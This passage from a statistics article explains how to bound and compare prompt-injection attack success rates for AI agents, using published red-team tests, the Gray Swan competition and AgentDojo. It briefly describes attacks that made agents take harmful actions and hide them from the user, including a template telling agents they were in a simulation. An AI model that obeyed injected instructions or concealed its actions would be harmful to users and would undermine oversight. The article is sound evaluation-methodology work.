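For 129 clean cases, the one-sided upper bound on the share of such cases in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed is 2.3%. The success rate per attempt can't be higher than that share, so the 2.3% bound holds for it too. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the bound per attempt would be 0.23%.

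Anthropic's results without the safeguards suggest that the attempts were far from independent. With extended thinking on, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, all in just 11 of the 129 cases. If attempts were independent, each with a 3.7% chance of success, about 40 cases would have had at least one success. A few environments were evidently vulnerable and most weren't. Ten attempts in one environment are therefore much less informative than one attempt in each of ten environments, which makes 2.3% the appropriate bound to quote.

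The second result concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm tested 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and the same was true of two other Claude models.

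With no successful attacks, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts are independent, but about 4.1% if only the 72 scenarios are. Clean results from three models don't amount to 216 independent scenarios, because all three models faced the same 72. Reporting the rate as 0.00% also suggests too much precision, since a single success would have made it 0.14%.

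The two tests differ in how strongly they show that auto mode stops attacks. In the browser test, attacks succeeded in 11 of 129 cases against Opus 5 without safeguards, and in 15 with extended thinking off. Against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, they succeeded in 81 cases without safeguards and in one with auto mode, which shows that the attacks worked and that the safeguards stopped nearly all of them.

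In the Claude Code test, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models with no safeguards, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The attacks can work on other models, and 19% of them succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access. But Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. The lack of successful attacks is therefore mostly evidence that attacks built for that model don't work on its successors.

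*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on side effects in medicine, recommends asking of any zero how thoroughly the researchers searched, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The formula accounts only for the number of patients or, in a security benchmark, attack attempts. An agent that never opens the page with the planted text will also score zero, however vulnerable it is. Anthropic guards against this in its browser test by selecting environments in which the model always sees the attack and using a program to check whether the attack succeeded.

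### Attacks unlike those tested

All these bounds are valid only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, as if both were drawn at random from the same population. Adding cases lowers the bounds but doesn't make this condition more likely to hold.

The rise in attack success rate from 11% to 81% in NIST's hijacking tests shows how badly the assumption can fail. The tasks were similar, and the main change was that the attacker had adapted to the target.

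Nobody could have predicted this from a confidence interval around the 11%. The Wilson interval's upper end is about 19% for 11 successes in 100 cases and about 13% for 110 in 1,000, so a larger sample with the same success rate would have put it even further from 81%. The testers developed the new attacks in AgentDojo's workspace environment, but they also worked in its other three environments, so an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the setting.

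Attacks can also succeed without being adapted to the target. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) took 40 AgentDojo cases on which GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, had an ASR of zero with no added defence. The upper bound for zero successes in 40 cases is 7.2%. They then had a language model rewrite the cases as attacks of a different type, and 7 of the 40 new versions succeeded (17.5%). They had accepted each rewrite for matching the requested type, not for succeeding.

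The same experiment shows that a zero is weak evidence about which defence is better. Four added defences also had an ASR of zero on the original 40 cases. On the new versions, attacks succeeded in anywhere from 1 of 40 cases with the best defence to 8 of 40 with the worst. However, the agent completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks with the best defence.

Chang and colleagues warn that a large benchmark does not necessarily contain a wide variety of attacks. LLMail-Inject, one of the collections they examined, has 208,095 different attack samples from a public competition. If a system resisted all of them, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.0014%. But the samples all target one email assistant in four scenarios, so the bound would mean little for an agent that writes code or browses the web.

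Anthropic accepts much of this. It warns in its system card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a "false sense of security", and says its own evaluations use attackers who refine their methods by interacting with a model. It also argues that these tests favour the attacker, who can optimise directly against the test scenarios and try many times. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target's setup and risks detection with each attempt. Zero successful attacks by an attacker who adapts is better evidence than zero from a fixed list.

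A result of zero successful attacks still applies only to the setting of the test. In Anthropic's coding test, with 200 attempts per scenario, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at least once in 4 of 40 scenarios, even with the screening of incoming data, which is only one part of auto mode, switched on. The gap between settings was wider for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that attacks on it never succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface with extended thinking.

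In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger ran a test aimed specifically at Claude Code's auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attacks succeeded in most of a small number of runs. This doesn't contradict the 4.1% bound, which was for attacks like Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios.

A bound can also fail for new attacks of the same type as those tested. If the developers of the third system had used the benchmark's 100 attacks to build its defence, zero successful attacks would show that the defence works on those 100, but wouldn't support a bound of 2.95% for others like them.

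### Whether to report the bound

Drug regulation already treats a zero count as an upper bound. Doctors sometimes report a side effect after a drug goes on sale that never appeared in its trials. The European Commission's 2009 guideline on product information for medicines requires the manufacturer to work out a frequency category for that side effect from the $3/n$ bound. In the guideline's example, none of 3,600 trial subjects had the reaction, so the bound is 1 in 1,200. The manufacturer must list the reaction as "rare", even though the data are also compatible with "very rare". Under the guideline, manufacturers also should not claim that a specific side effect is absent.

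AI security results need something similar, because people read a zero reported on its own as meaning the problem is solved. The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* in response to Anthropic's system card, which included the 129 cases with no successful attacks. Yet if the true success rate were 1%, 129 independent cases would still produce no successful attacks 27% of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, on the company's earlier work on browser agents, describes a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk.

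However, the bound can make a good system look worse than it is. A system with a true attack success rate of 0.01% would almost certainly get through 30 cases without a successful attack, but its published bound would be 9.5% because the suite was small. Hammad and colleagues raise the same objection in medicine, where the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. In their example, 6,000 patients take a drug for six months and none has liver failure. The bound is 1 case per 1,000 person-years, which is 100 times the rate in people who don't take the drug.

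The objection is a good reason not to print the bound as if it were an estimate of the rate. After 30 clean cases, with a uniform prior, the true rate is as likely to be below 2.2% as above it, so 9.5% is a pessimistic guess. According to Hammad and colleagues, Bayesian methods that use historical data are an increasingly popular alternative. These would help when a system has a long record against similar attacks.

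Publishing the zero alone would be worse, because it rewards vendors for testing less. A system with a true attack success rate of 3% has a 40% chance of showing no successful attacks on 30 cases, but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance on 300. A vendor who wants to advertise 0% therefore has a reason to keep the suite small. If the vendor must also publish the upper bound, a small suite gives a high bound, which the vendor can lower by running more cases. Another 269 cases without a successful attack would lower the good system's bound from 9.5% to below 1%.

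For the browser test, a fair entry would be "0 of 129 cases, ten attempts each; one-sided 95% upper bound 2.3%", with a note on who wrote the attacks and which models they used to develop them. Readers shouldn't rank systems by their bounds when the suites differ in size, since 0 of 30 and 0 of 300 give very different bounds for systems that may be equally good. They also shouldn't read much into the difference between no successful attacks and one. An attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 with auto mode in one of the same 129 cases, which gives a bound of 3.6%.

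## Related cases and repeated attempts

The formulas so far assume that every case is independent. But in the invented benchmark, each scenario has five cases, and attacks on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If the agent never opens the folder that holds the planted text, all five attacks fail for the same reason. Ten runs of a single case are even more alike, because they differ only in the randomness of the model's answers. Counting each of these verdicts as separate evidence makes the interval too narrow.

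### The design effect

A cluster is a group of verdicts that tend to agree. The within-cluster correlation, written $\rho$, is the correlation between two verdicts from the same cluster, scoring success as 1 and failure as 0. It is 0 if the verdicts are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.3 for the scenarios of the invented benchmark, and System A's ASR over cases is 20%. If one attack in a scenario succeeds, another attack in that scenario has a 44% chance of succeeding, compared with 14% if the first one fails.

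Let $v$ be the variance of one verdict. The total of $m$ independent verdicts has variance $mv$. If the verdicts are correlated, each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs adds $\rho v$, and the variance becomes

$$mv+m(m-1)\rho v = mv\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of cases by it gives the effective number of cases, which is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise rate.

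With five cases per scenario and a correlation of 0.3 within scenarios, the design effect is 2.2, so the 100 cases give about as much information as 45 independent ones. Using 45 in the Wilson formula, with the same observed rates, widens A's 95% interval from 13–29% to about 11–34% and B's from 7–20% to about 5–25%.

| Correlation within scenarios | Design effect | Effective cases | 95% interval for A |
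|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 13% to 29% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 71 | 12% to 31% |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 45 | 11% to 34% |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 29 | 9% to 38% |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 8% to 42% |

These wider intervals are for claims about new scenarios, not about the fixed list of 100 cases.

A correlation of 0.3 between attempts on the same case is realistic for security benchmarks. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, and all the successes came from 11 of the 129 cases. Even if they were spread as evenly as possible over those 11 cases, the correlation would be about one third. Ten attempts on one case therefore gave at most about as much information as 2.4 attempts on separate cases.

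More attempts on the same cases soon stop helping. However large $m$ is, a cluster is never worth more than $1/\rho$ independent verdicts, or 3.3 at a correlation of 0.3. The job-search company Indeed worked out in a 2026 post on its engineering blog that with $k$ runs per input, the interval width relative to a single run is $\sqrt{(1+(k-1)\rho)/k}$, which can't fall below $\sqrt\rho$. At a correlation of 0.3, five runs cut the width to 66% of its single-run value, 25 runs cut it to 57%, and unlimited runs would cut it to 55%. The correlation varies a lot in practice, and Indeed's estimates on a question-answering benchmark ranged from about 0 to 0.9.

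### Clustered standard errors

The design effect formula needs a value for the correlation. A clustered standard error avoids this by measuring the agreement directly from the results. For each cluster, add up how far its verdicts lie from the overall rate $\bar s$, square the sum, and then combine the clusters:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

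Miller uses a nearly identical version, which starts from the ordinary variance and adds a product of deviations for every pair of cases in the same cluster.

System A averages one success per scenario. Suppose all five attacks succeed in one scenario, four in another, two in each of two others, and one in each of seven, while the remaining nine scenarios have none. The sums of deviations by scenario are 4, 3, 1, 1, seven zeros, and nine values of −1. Their squares add up to 36, so the clustered standard error is $\sqrt{36}/100$, or 6 percentage points, compared with 4 from the ordinary formula. The clustered variance is 2.25 times the ordinary one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between attacks in the same scenario.

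Miller computed clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three ordinary benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. This is a design effect of about 9, so roughly 9,600 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test that repeats the same problems in different languages, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same problem. It was 1.10 on another reading test, which has only three or four questions per passage.

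Choosing the clusters can be harder than doing the arithmetic. Each AgentDojo case belongs to two clusters, one for its user task and one for its injection task. The 629 cases come from 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. If the correlation between cases sharing an injection task were 0.3, the published margin of ±3.9 points around GPT-4o's 47.7% would grow to about ±11, an increase that clustering by user task alone would miss.

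The usual interval extends 1.96 clustered standard errors to each side of the rate. This works poorly with few clusters. If the invented benchmark had exactly one success in every scenario, the deviations in each scenario would sum to zero, so the clustered standard error would also be zero. If the five cases in a scenario always agreed, the method would reduce to a Wald interval for 20 observations. At a true rate of 5%, 36% of such tests would have no successes and give an interval of 0% to 0%.

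Bowyer and colleagues tested these intervals in simulations ranging from 10 questions in 2 clusters to 300 questions in 60. One size, 100 questions in 20 clusters, matches the invented benchmark. Intervals that ignored the clusters had the wrong coverage, and clustered normal intervals still failed in the small simulations. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian model with clusters had the right coverage across sizes.

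The simulation was a harsh test, since the average correlation within clusters was about 0.6, twice the value assumed here. The Bayesian model also had an advantage because it used the same priors that generated the data. With other priors, its coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal intervals.

For a small benchmark with a known scenario structure, the Wilson formula with an effective number of cases is a reasonable compromise. Its interval always has some width and never goes below zero. But 20 scenarios give only a rough estimate of the correlation, so it is safer to compute the interval for several plausible correlations, as in the table above, than to rely on one estimate.

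### Giving each scenario its own rate

The beta-binomial model is the simplest of the Bayesian alternatives. Each scenario has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate $\theta$, and the cases within the scenario are independent given that rate:

$$\theta_t\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(d\theta,\;d(1-\theta)\big),\qquad Y_t\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(m,\theta_t).$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of successes in scenario $t$. The parameter $d$ controls how similar the scenarios are, and the within-scenario correlation is $1/(1+d)$. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a $d$ of 2.3.

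Bowyer and colleagues fit this model in a few lines of Python. The program draws thousands of pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from their priors, weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed scenario counts, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values of $\theta$. The credible interval allows for uncertainty about the correlation as well as the rate, and it still has some width when every attack fails. The data then contain little information about the correlation, though, so the upper end depends heavily on the prior for $d$. Anyone who publishes such an interval should state that prior.

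The beta-binomial model is a small hierarchical model, in which rates at one level vary around a rate at the level above. A larger one could group attempts within cases and cases within scenarios, or include separate effects for user tasks and injection tasks in AgentDojo. *HiBayES*, a UK AI Security Institute project by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, provides a framework for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation results with this nested structure.

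Some benchmarks are long lists of attack prompts with no stated scenarios. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group such prompts automatically by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and clustering prompts with similar embeddings. All prompts in a cluster share one success rate, and the overall rate is the plain average of the cluster rates. The method treats the number of clusters as unknown and gives more weight to groupings that fit the results better.

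One study fitted a model that groups prompts into clusters, using four sets of attacks from Garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner. It ran every prompt 25 times on two small language models. On prompts left out of the fitting, the model's average prediction error was 4% to 73% lower with clusters than without. Treating the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

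The gain was largest for prompts that ask the model to output terminal control codes. One of the four sets is a prompt injection test, which hides instructions in text the model is asked to translate into French. The error on that set fell by only 4% for one model and about 20% for the other. Both models have 2.8 billion parameters and are far weaker than current agents, so the gain may not be the same size for those agents.

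The averaging can also change a comparison between models. On the control-code prompts, the ordinary rates were 31% for one model and 21% for the other, but the clustered estimates were 26% and 24%. A topic with 20 near-identical prompts no longer counts 20 times, which makes sense if the prompt writers just found that topic easy to write for, but less so if real attackers also prefer it.

For the first of those two models, the ordinary interval was 22% to 40%, while the clustered statistical model gave 24% to 28%. Correcting for related prompts normally widens an interval. This one is narrower because it describes the average over the topics already on the list, for which 25 runs per prompt provide a lot of data. It does not account for the chance that another list would have contained different topics, so it is too narrow for a claim about new attacks.

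### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that is an extreme case of many attempts on few scenarios. The security company Gray Swan invited people to attack agents based on 13 models. A successful attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also keep the agent from mentioning that action in its final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded, an ASR over attempts of 3.2%.

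If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval around 3.2% would be about 0.13 percentage points wide. But there were more than 6,600 attempts per scenario on average, so even a correlation of 0.01 within scenarios would cut the effective number of attempts to about 4,000, and a correlation of 0.1 would cut it to about 400.

Dziemian and colleagues publish very narrow intervals for the three types of agent in the competition. For agents that use software tools, the rate is 4.82%, with an interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow requires about 90,000 independent attempts, but there were only 18 tool-use scenarios. The interval gives little information about the rate on 18 new scenarios.

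The attempts were also related through the people who made them. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One participant's template, which told the agent it was in a simulated environment, accounted for 63 nearly identical successes across 21 scenarios and nine models. Clustering by scenario alone wouldn't capture this dependence between attempts.

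Dziemian and colleagues argue that the ranking of the models still reflects real differences, because most models faced a similar number of attackers and the order stayed largely stable throughout the competition. This is good evidence that the ranking isn't due to chance differences in who attacked which model, but weaker evidence that the order would hold on other scenarios, since the competition used the same set of scenarios throughout.

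The success rate per attempt can be much lower than the share of scenarios with at least one success. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. Yet attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the reported results, or 35%. If the scenarios are treated as independent, the Wilson interval for that share is 22% to 51%. The share also depends on the number of attempts, which averaged more than 300 per scenario.

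The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all attempts, submitted or not. Dividing by submissions would make the agents look four times as vulnerable, partly because participants tended to submit attempts that had worked.

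### Pooling attempts or averaging cases

There are two ways to combine attempts into one rate, and they differ when some cases receive more attempts than others. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, a paper on supervising coding agents, define both. The pooled rate is all successes divided by all attempts. The average over cases works out a rate for each case first, and then gives every case equal weight:

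$$\text{pooled}=\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i n_i},\qquad \text{average over cases}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n_i},$$

where case $i$ has $c_i$ successes in $n_i$ attempts and there are $N$ cases.

Suppose one case has 20 successes in 40 attempts and another has none in 10. The pooled rate is 40%, and the average over cases is 25%. The pooled rate is higher because the testers made four times as many attempts on the case where they were succeeding. Participants in a competition constantly choose which cases to focus on, so the pooled rate partly measures those choices. A benchmark should normally report the average over cases, since the designers chose the cases and can defend giving them equal weight.

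The simplest remedy is to give every case the same number of attempts, which makes the two rates equal. Testers should fix that number in advance. If they stop at the first success, a case with a true rate of 50% per attempt will have an observed rate of 69% on average, because a success on the first attempt counts as 100%. Attempts that crash or time out cause a similar problem. Dinu and Zeba leave out cases with missing attempts and list them with the reason, but warn that the remaining cases may be unrepresentative.

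### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

An attacker who can send the same malicious email to an agent many times needs only one success. ASR@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts on a case succeeds, averaged over the cases. With $k=1$, it is the ordinary attack success rate.

The direct way to measure ASR@5 is to run each case five times and check whether any attempt succeeded. If there are more attempts than that, a better estimate uses all of them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard formula to measure how often at least one of $k$ programs written by a model is correct. For $c$ successes in $n$ attempts on a case,

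$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success. If the attempts are independent, each group of $k$ is a fair sample of what $k$ new attempts would do, so the formula is right on average.

With 3 successes in 25 attempts and $k=5$, there are 53,130 groups of five attempts, and 26,334 of them contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is therefore $1-26{,}334/53{,}130$, or about 50%. Using the observed rate of 12% in the formula $1-(1-p)^5$ gives 47%. Chen and colleagues point out that this shortcut underestimates the chance on average. The chance rises more slowly at higher $p$, so overestimating $p$ raises the answer by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

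The 50% is still a rough estimate. The Wilson interval for 3 successes in 25 is 4% to 30%, which translates to a 19% to 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Averaging over many cases makes the figure for the whole benchmark more precise, but a table of ASR@5 for individual cases would be mostly noise.

The formula can't estimate ASR@k for a $k$ larger than the number of attempts. It also requires the attempts to be independent runs of the same case. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that use the number of test cases in a single submission as $n$. The equivalent mistake in security would be to treat 25 different attacks as 25 attempts on one case. An attack that learns from each failure also needs separate treatment, and Dinu and Zeba count its whole sequence of attempts as a single trial with its own fixed budget.

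### Why the average rate isn't enough

ASR@10 can't be calculated from the average success rate for one attempt alone, which is often all that reports give. System B's average is 12%. If every case has the same 12% chance, ASR@10 is $1-0.88^{10}$, or 72%. If half the cases are immune and the other half succeed 24% of the time, the average is still 12%, but ASR@10 is $0.5\times(1-0.76^{10})$, or 47%.

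| How the cases behave | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed 12% of the time | 12% | 72% | 100% |
| Half are immune, half succeed 24% of the time | 12% | 47% | 50% |
| Rates follow a beta distribution, with a correlation of 0.3 between attempts | 12% | 42% | 68% |
| 12% always succeed, the rest never do | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The first row gives the highest possible ASR@k for a given average rate, so extrapolating from the average overstates the risk whenever success rates differ between cases. The second and third rows reverse order between 10 and 100 attempts, so one system can look safer than another after 10 attempts but more dangerous after 100. Distinguishing these possibilities requires repeated attempts on the same cases.

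In its hijacking tests, NIST repeated the attack 25 times on each of five injection tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every case had been equally vulnerable, the rate would have risen to nearly 100%, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others. A case that resisted all 25 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 11% per attempt, so it wasn't necessarily immune.

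NIST recommends testing repeated attempts for applications where attackers can easily try again, and the 80% success rate is more relevant there. If an attacker has only one chance, or if a first failure would alert the defenders, the 57% rate for a single attempt is more relevant.

### Predicting more attempts than anyone ran

Automated attackers may make thousands of attempts, which is more than most testers can afford on every case. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER for predicting ASR@N at a large number of attempts $N$ from a smaller number $n$. It assumes that the success rates of the cases follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, as in the third row of the table. The first step is to find the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best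 fit the success counts. For large $N$, the share of cases that still resist shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, so the prediction starts from the measured ASR@n and scales the remainder:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}N}=1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

In the third row of the table, $\alpha$ is 0.28 and ASR@10 is 42%. The formula predicts 69% for 100 attempts, close to the exact 68%. A small $\alpha$ means that many cases have success rates near zero, so the share of cases with no successful attack falls slowly as attempts increase.

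Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, using three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for the baseline, which extrapolates separately from each request's observed rate.

The baseline does badly because it treats a request with no successes as immune. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of producing none in 1,000. SABER estimates how many such requests there are from the overall pattern of counts.

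The largest error SABER made among the 12 combinations was 6.1 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the measured figure was 88.6%. Cutting the benchmark from 159 requests to 40 raised SABER's average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points, which was still lower than the baseline's.

Two assumptions limit where SABER applies. One is that attempts on the same case are independent and have the same chance of success. This fits an attacker who samples random variations, but not one who learns from failures. The other is the beta distribution, which cannot represent cases that are truly immune, so the predicted ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. If a fixed rule outside the language model blocks half the attacks completely, the true ASR@N cannot exceed 50%, and the prediction will be too high once N is large enough. Feng and colleagues found that the beta distribution fitted their jailbreak data, but the refusals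 in those attacks came from the models themselves.

SABER's published confidence interval is also too narrow for a small benchmark, because it includes the uncertainty in $\alpha$ but not the uncertainty in the measured ASR@n. With 40 cases and a measured ASR@n of 50%, sampling error in that figure alone is about ±15 points for a claim about new cases.

### An interval for ASR@k

The Wilson formula doesn't fit ASR@k directly, because the estimate for each case can be any fraction between 0 and 1. A bootstrap over whole scenarios avoids this problem and also accounts for related cases. The procedure starts by calculating ASR@k for every case with the formula from Chen and colleagues. Each round then draws 20 scenarios at random, with replacement, from the 20 in the benchmark, keeps all the cases and attempts that belong to each, and averages the ASR@k values. After thousands of rounds, the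 middle 95% of the averages gives the confidence interval.

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.special import comb

def interval(successes, n, k, draws=10_000):
    # successes: one row per scenario, one column per case
    case_rates = 1 - comb(n - successes, k) / comb(n, k)
    scenario_rates = case_rates.mean(axis=1)
    t = len(scenario_rates)
    picks = np.random.default_rng(0).integers(t, size=(draws, t))
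    return np.percentile(scenario_rates[picks].mean(axis=1), [2.5, 97.5])
```

This version assumes that every scenario has the same number of cases. If the numbers differ, each repetition should average over all the cases drawn, so that larger scenarios keep their larger weight.

Resampling the attempts within each case, as well as the cases themselves, counts the randomness between runs twice. In Indeed's simulations with 200 inputs, intervals from this method contained the true rate about 99% of the time and were wider than necessary, while resampling only whole inputs gave coverage of about 95%. Resampling attempts is also a problem for ASR@k, because drawing with replacement creates duplicates and the formula needs $n$ separate attempts.

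Indeed's results are encouraging, but its conditions were easier than those of most security benchmarks. Its simulations used 100 to 400 independent inputs, a success rate of 70% and a correlation of only 0.025, while the invented benchmark has 20 scenarios and lower success rates. Bowyer and colleagues found that a clustered bootstrap didn't have reliable coverage at small sample sizes. With system A's example counts and one attempt per case, the bootstrap interval is about 9% to 33%, while the Wilson formula with 45 effective cases gives 11% to 34%.

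For 20 scenarios, widening the bootstrap interval by about 10% corrects the standard error and the normal multiplier for the small number of clusters. It doesn't correct for scenarios that the sample missed, which is the main danger when successes are rare. If only one scenario had any successes, 36% of the bootstrap samples would leave it out, and the lower end of the interval would be zero. The beta-binomial model is a better choice for the rate per attempt when so few scenarios have successes.

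If no attempt succeeds in any scenario, the bootstrap gives an interval of 0% to 0%. The bound for zero successes then applies to the number of scenarios rather than attempts, as it did for the 72 scenarios in the Claude Code test. For 20 scenarios, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 14%, however many attempts the testers made in each.

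## Comparing two systems and choosing the number of cases

On the invented benchmark's 100 cases, attacks succeeded 20 times against system A and 12 times against system B, so B looks safer by 8 percentage points. The 95% Wilson intervals, 13% to 29% for A and 7% to 20% for B, overlap. This overlap doesn't show that the systems are equally safe or that the data can't distinguish them, though people often read it that way.

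### An interval for the difference

For the true rates to be equal, somewhere in the overlap, A's result must be too high, B's too low, or both. Two large errors in opposite directions are much less likely than one. Errors in independent results therefore combine as squares:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}.$$

The standard errors are 4.0 points for A and 3.25 for B. The standard error of the difference is 5.2 points, which is less than their sum of 7.25. Checking whether the two intervals overlap effectively uses the sum, so it is too strict. If attacks had succeeded on 24 cases against A, its interval would be 17% to 33% and would still overlap B's, but the interval for the difference would be about 1 to 23 points, which excludes zero.

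With the actual counts, the normal interval for the difference is 8 points plus or minus 10.1. It has the same weakness at low counts as the Wald interval for a single rate. Robert Newcombe's 1998 method avoids this by building the interval from the Wilson limits, written $l$ and $u$ here:

$$\text{lower}=d-\sqrt{(\hat p_A-l_A)^2+(u_B-\hat p_B)^2},\qquad \text{upper}=d+\sqrt{(u_A-\hat p_A)^2+(\hat p_B-l_B)^2},$$

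where $d=\hat p_A-\hat p_B$. For A and B it gives −2.3 to 18.2 points, almost the same as the normal interval. The two methods differ more when successes are rare. If no attack had succeeded against either system, Newcombe's interval would still run from −3.7 to 3.7 points.

Bowyer and colleagues found that the normal interval for a difference had coverage far below its stated level in small simulated benchmarks. They mention Newcombe's method as a better one. The Python library statsmodels provides it as *confint_proportions_2indep*, although their paper says that common libraries lack it.

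### Using the verdicts case by case

These intervals treat A's 100 results and B's 100 results as unrelated, although both systems faced the same cases. The verdicts for each case contain more information:

| | Attack on B succeeded | Attack on B failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack on A succeeded** | 9 | 11 |
| **Attack on A failed** | 3 | 77 |

A paired analysis scores each case +1 if the attack succeeded only against A, −1 if it succeeded only against B, and 0 if both systems had the same result. The average score is still 8 points. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the 100 scores divided by $\sqrt{100}$, or 3.7 points, so the interval is 8 ± 7.2 points, or 0.8 to 15.2.

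The interval is narrower because an unusually easy attack tends to raise both rates, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of that effect. Miller expresses the gain through the correlation $r$ between the two systems' scores:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}.$$

Here $r$ is 0.51, which halves the variance. Miller calls this a "free" reduction and expects positive correlations even between unrelated models. The reduction isn't available if an attacker wrote different attacks for each system or a developer published only totals.

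McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 14 cases on which the systems differ. If A and B were equally vulnerable, each of those cases would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test computes the probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 in 14 tosses. This p-value is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the paired interval excludes zero, which implies a p-value below 0.05 (about 0.03).

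The two results differ because 14 disagreements can split in only a few ways. Declaring a difference at 11 to 3 or anything more uneven gives a false alarm in 5.7% of tests in which the systems are equal. Requiring at least 12 to 2 lowers this to 1.3%. The normal approximation smooths over this jump and counts 11 to 3 as a significant difference. The exact test does not, because it keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%. With hundreds of disagreements, the jumps would be tiny and the two methods would agree.

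A result that depends on the choice between these methods is weak evidence that the two systems differ. B did better on this benchmark and is probably safer, but a few different verdicts could have reversed either method's conclusion.

Anyone who has the verdicts can compute both the unpaired interval and the exact test in a few lines:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest
from statsmodels.stats.proportion import confint_proportions_2indep

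print(confint_proportions_2indep(20, 100, 12, 100, method="newcomb"))
# -0.023 to 0.182
print(binomtest(11, 14).pvalue)  # 0.057
```

The p-value depends on how many losses the two systems share, which can't be worked out from the totals alone. If A also lost all 12 of the cases that B lost, the cases lost by only one system would split 8 to 0, and the p-value would be 0.008. If the systems had no losses in common, the split would be 20 to 12 and the p-value 0.22. A developer who publishes a verdict for every case lets others make the better, case-by-case comparison, even with systems built after the test.

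### When the disagreements share a scenario

McNemar's test and the paired interval both assume that cases are independent, but cases from the same scenario usually aren't. Miller addresses this by computing a clustered standard error from the paired scores.

Suppose the attack succeeded only against A on four cases in one scenario, three in another, and one in each of four more. The three cases that went the other way are each in a different scenario from these and from each other. The clustered standard error is then 5.4 points, and the interval widens to 8 plus or minus 10.5 points. An exact test can also account for the scenarios by randomly swapping the labels A and B for whole scenarios. That test gives a p-value of 0.25, because two scenarios supply most of the difference.

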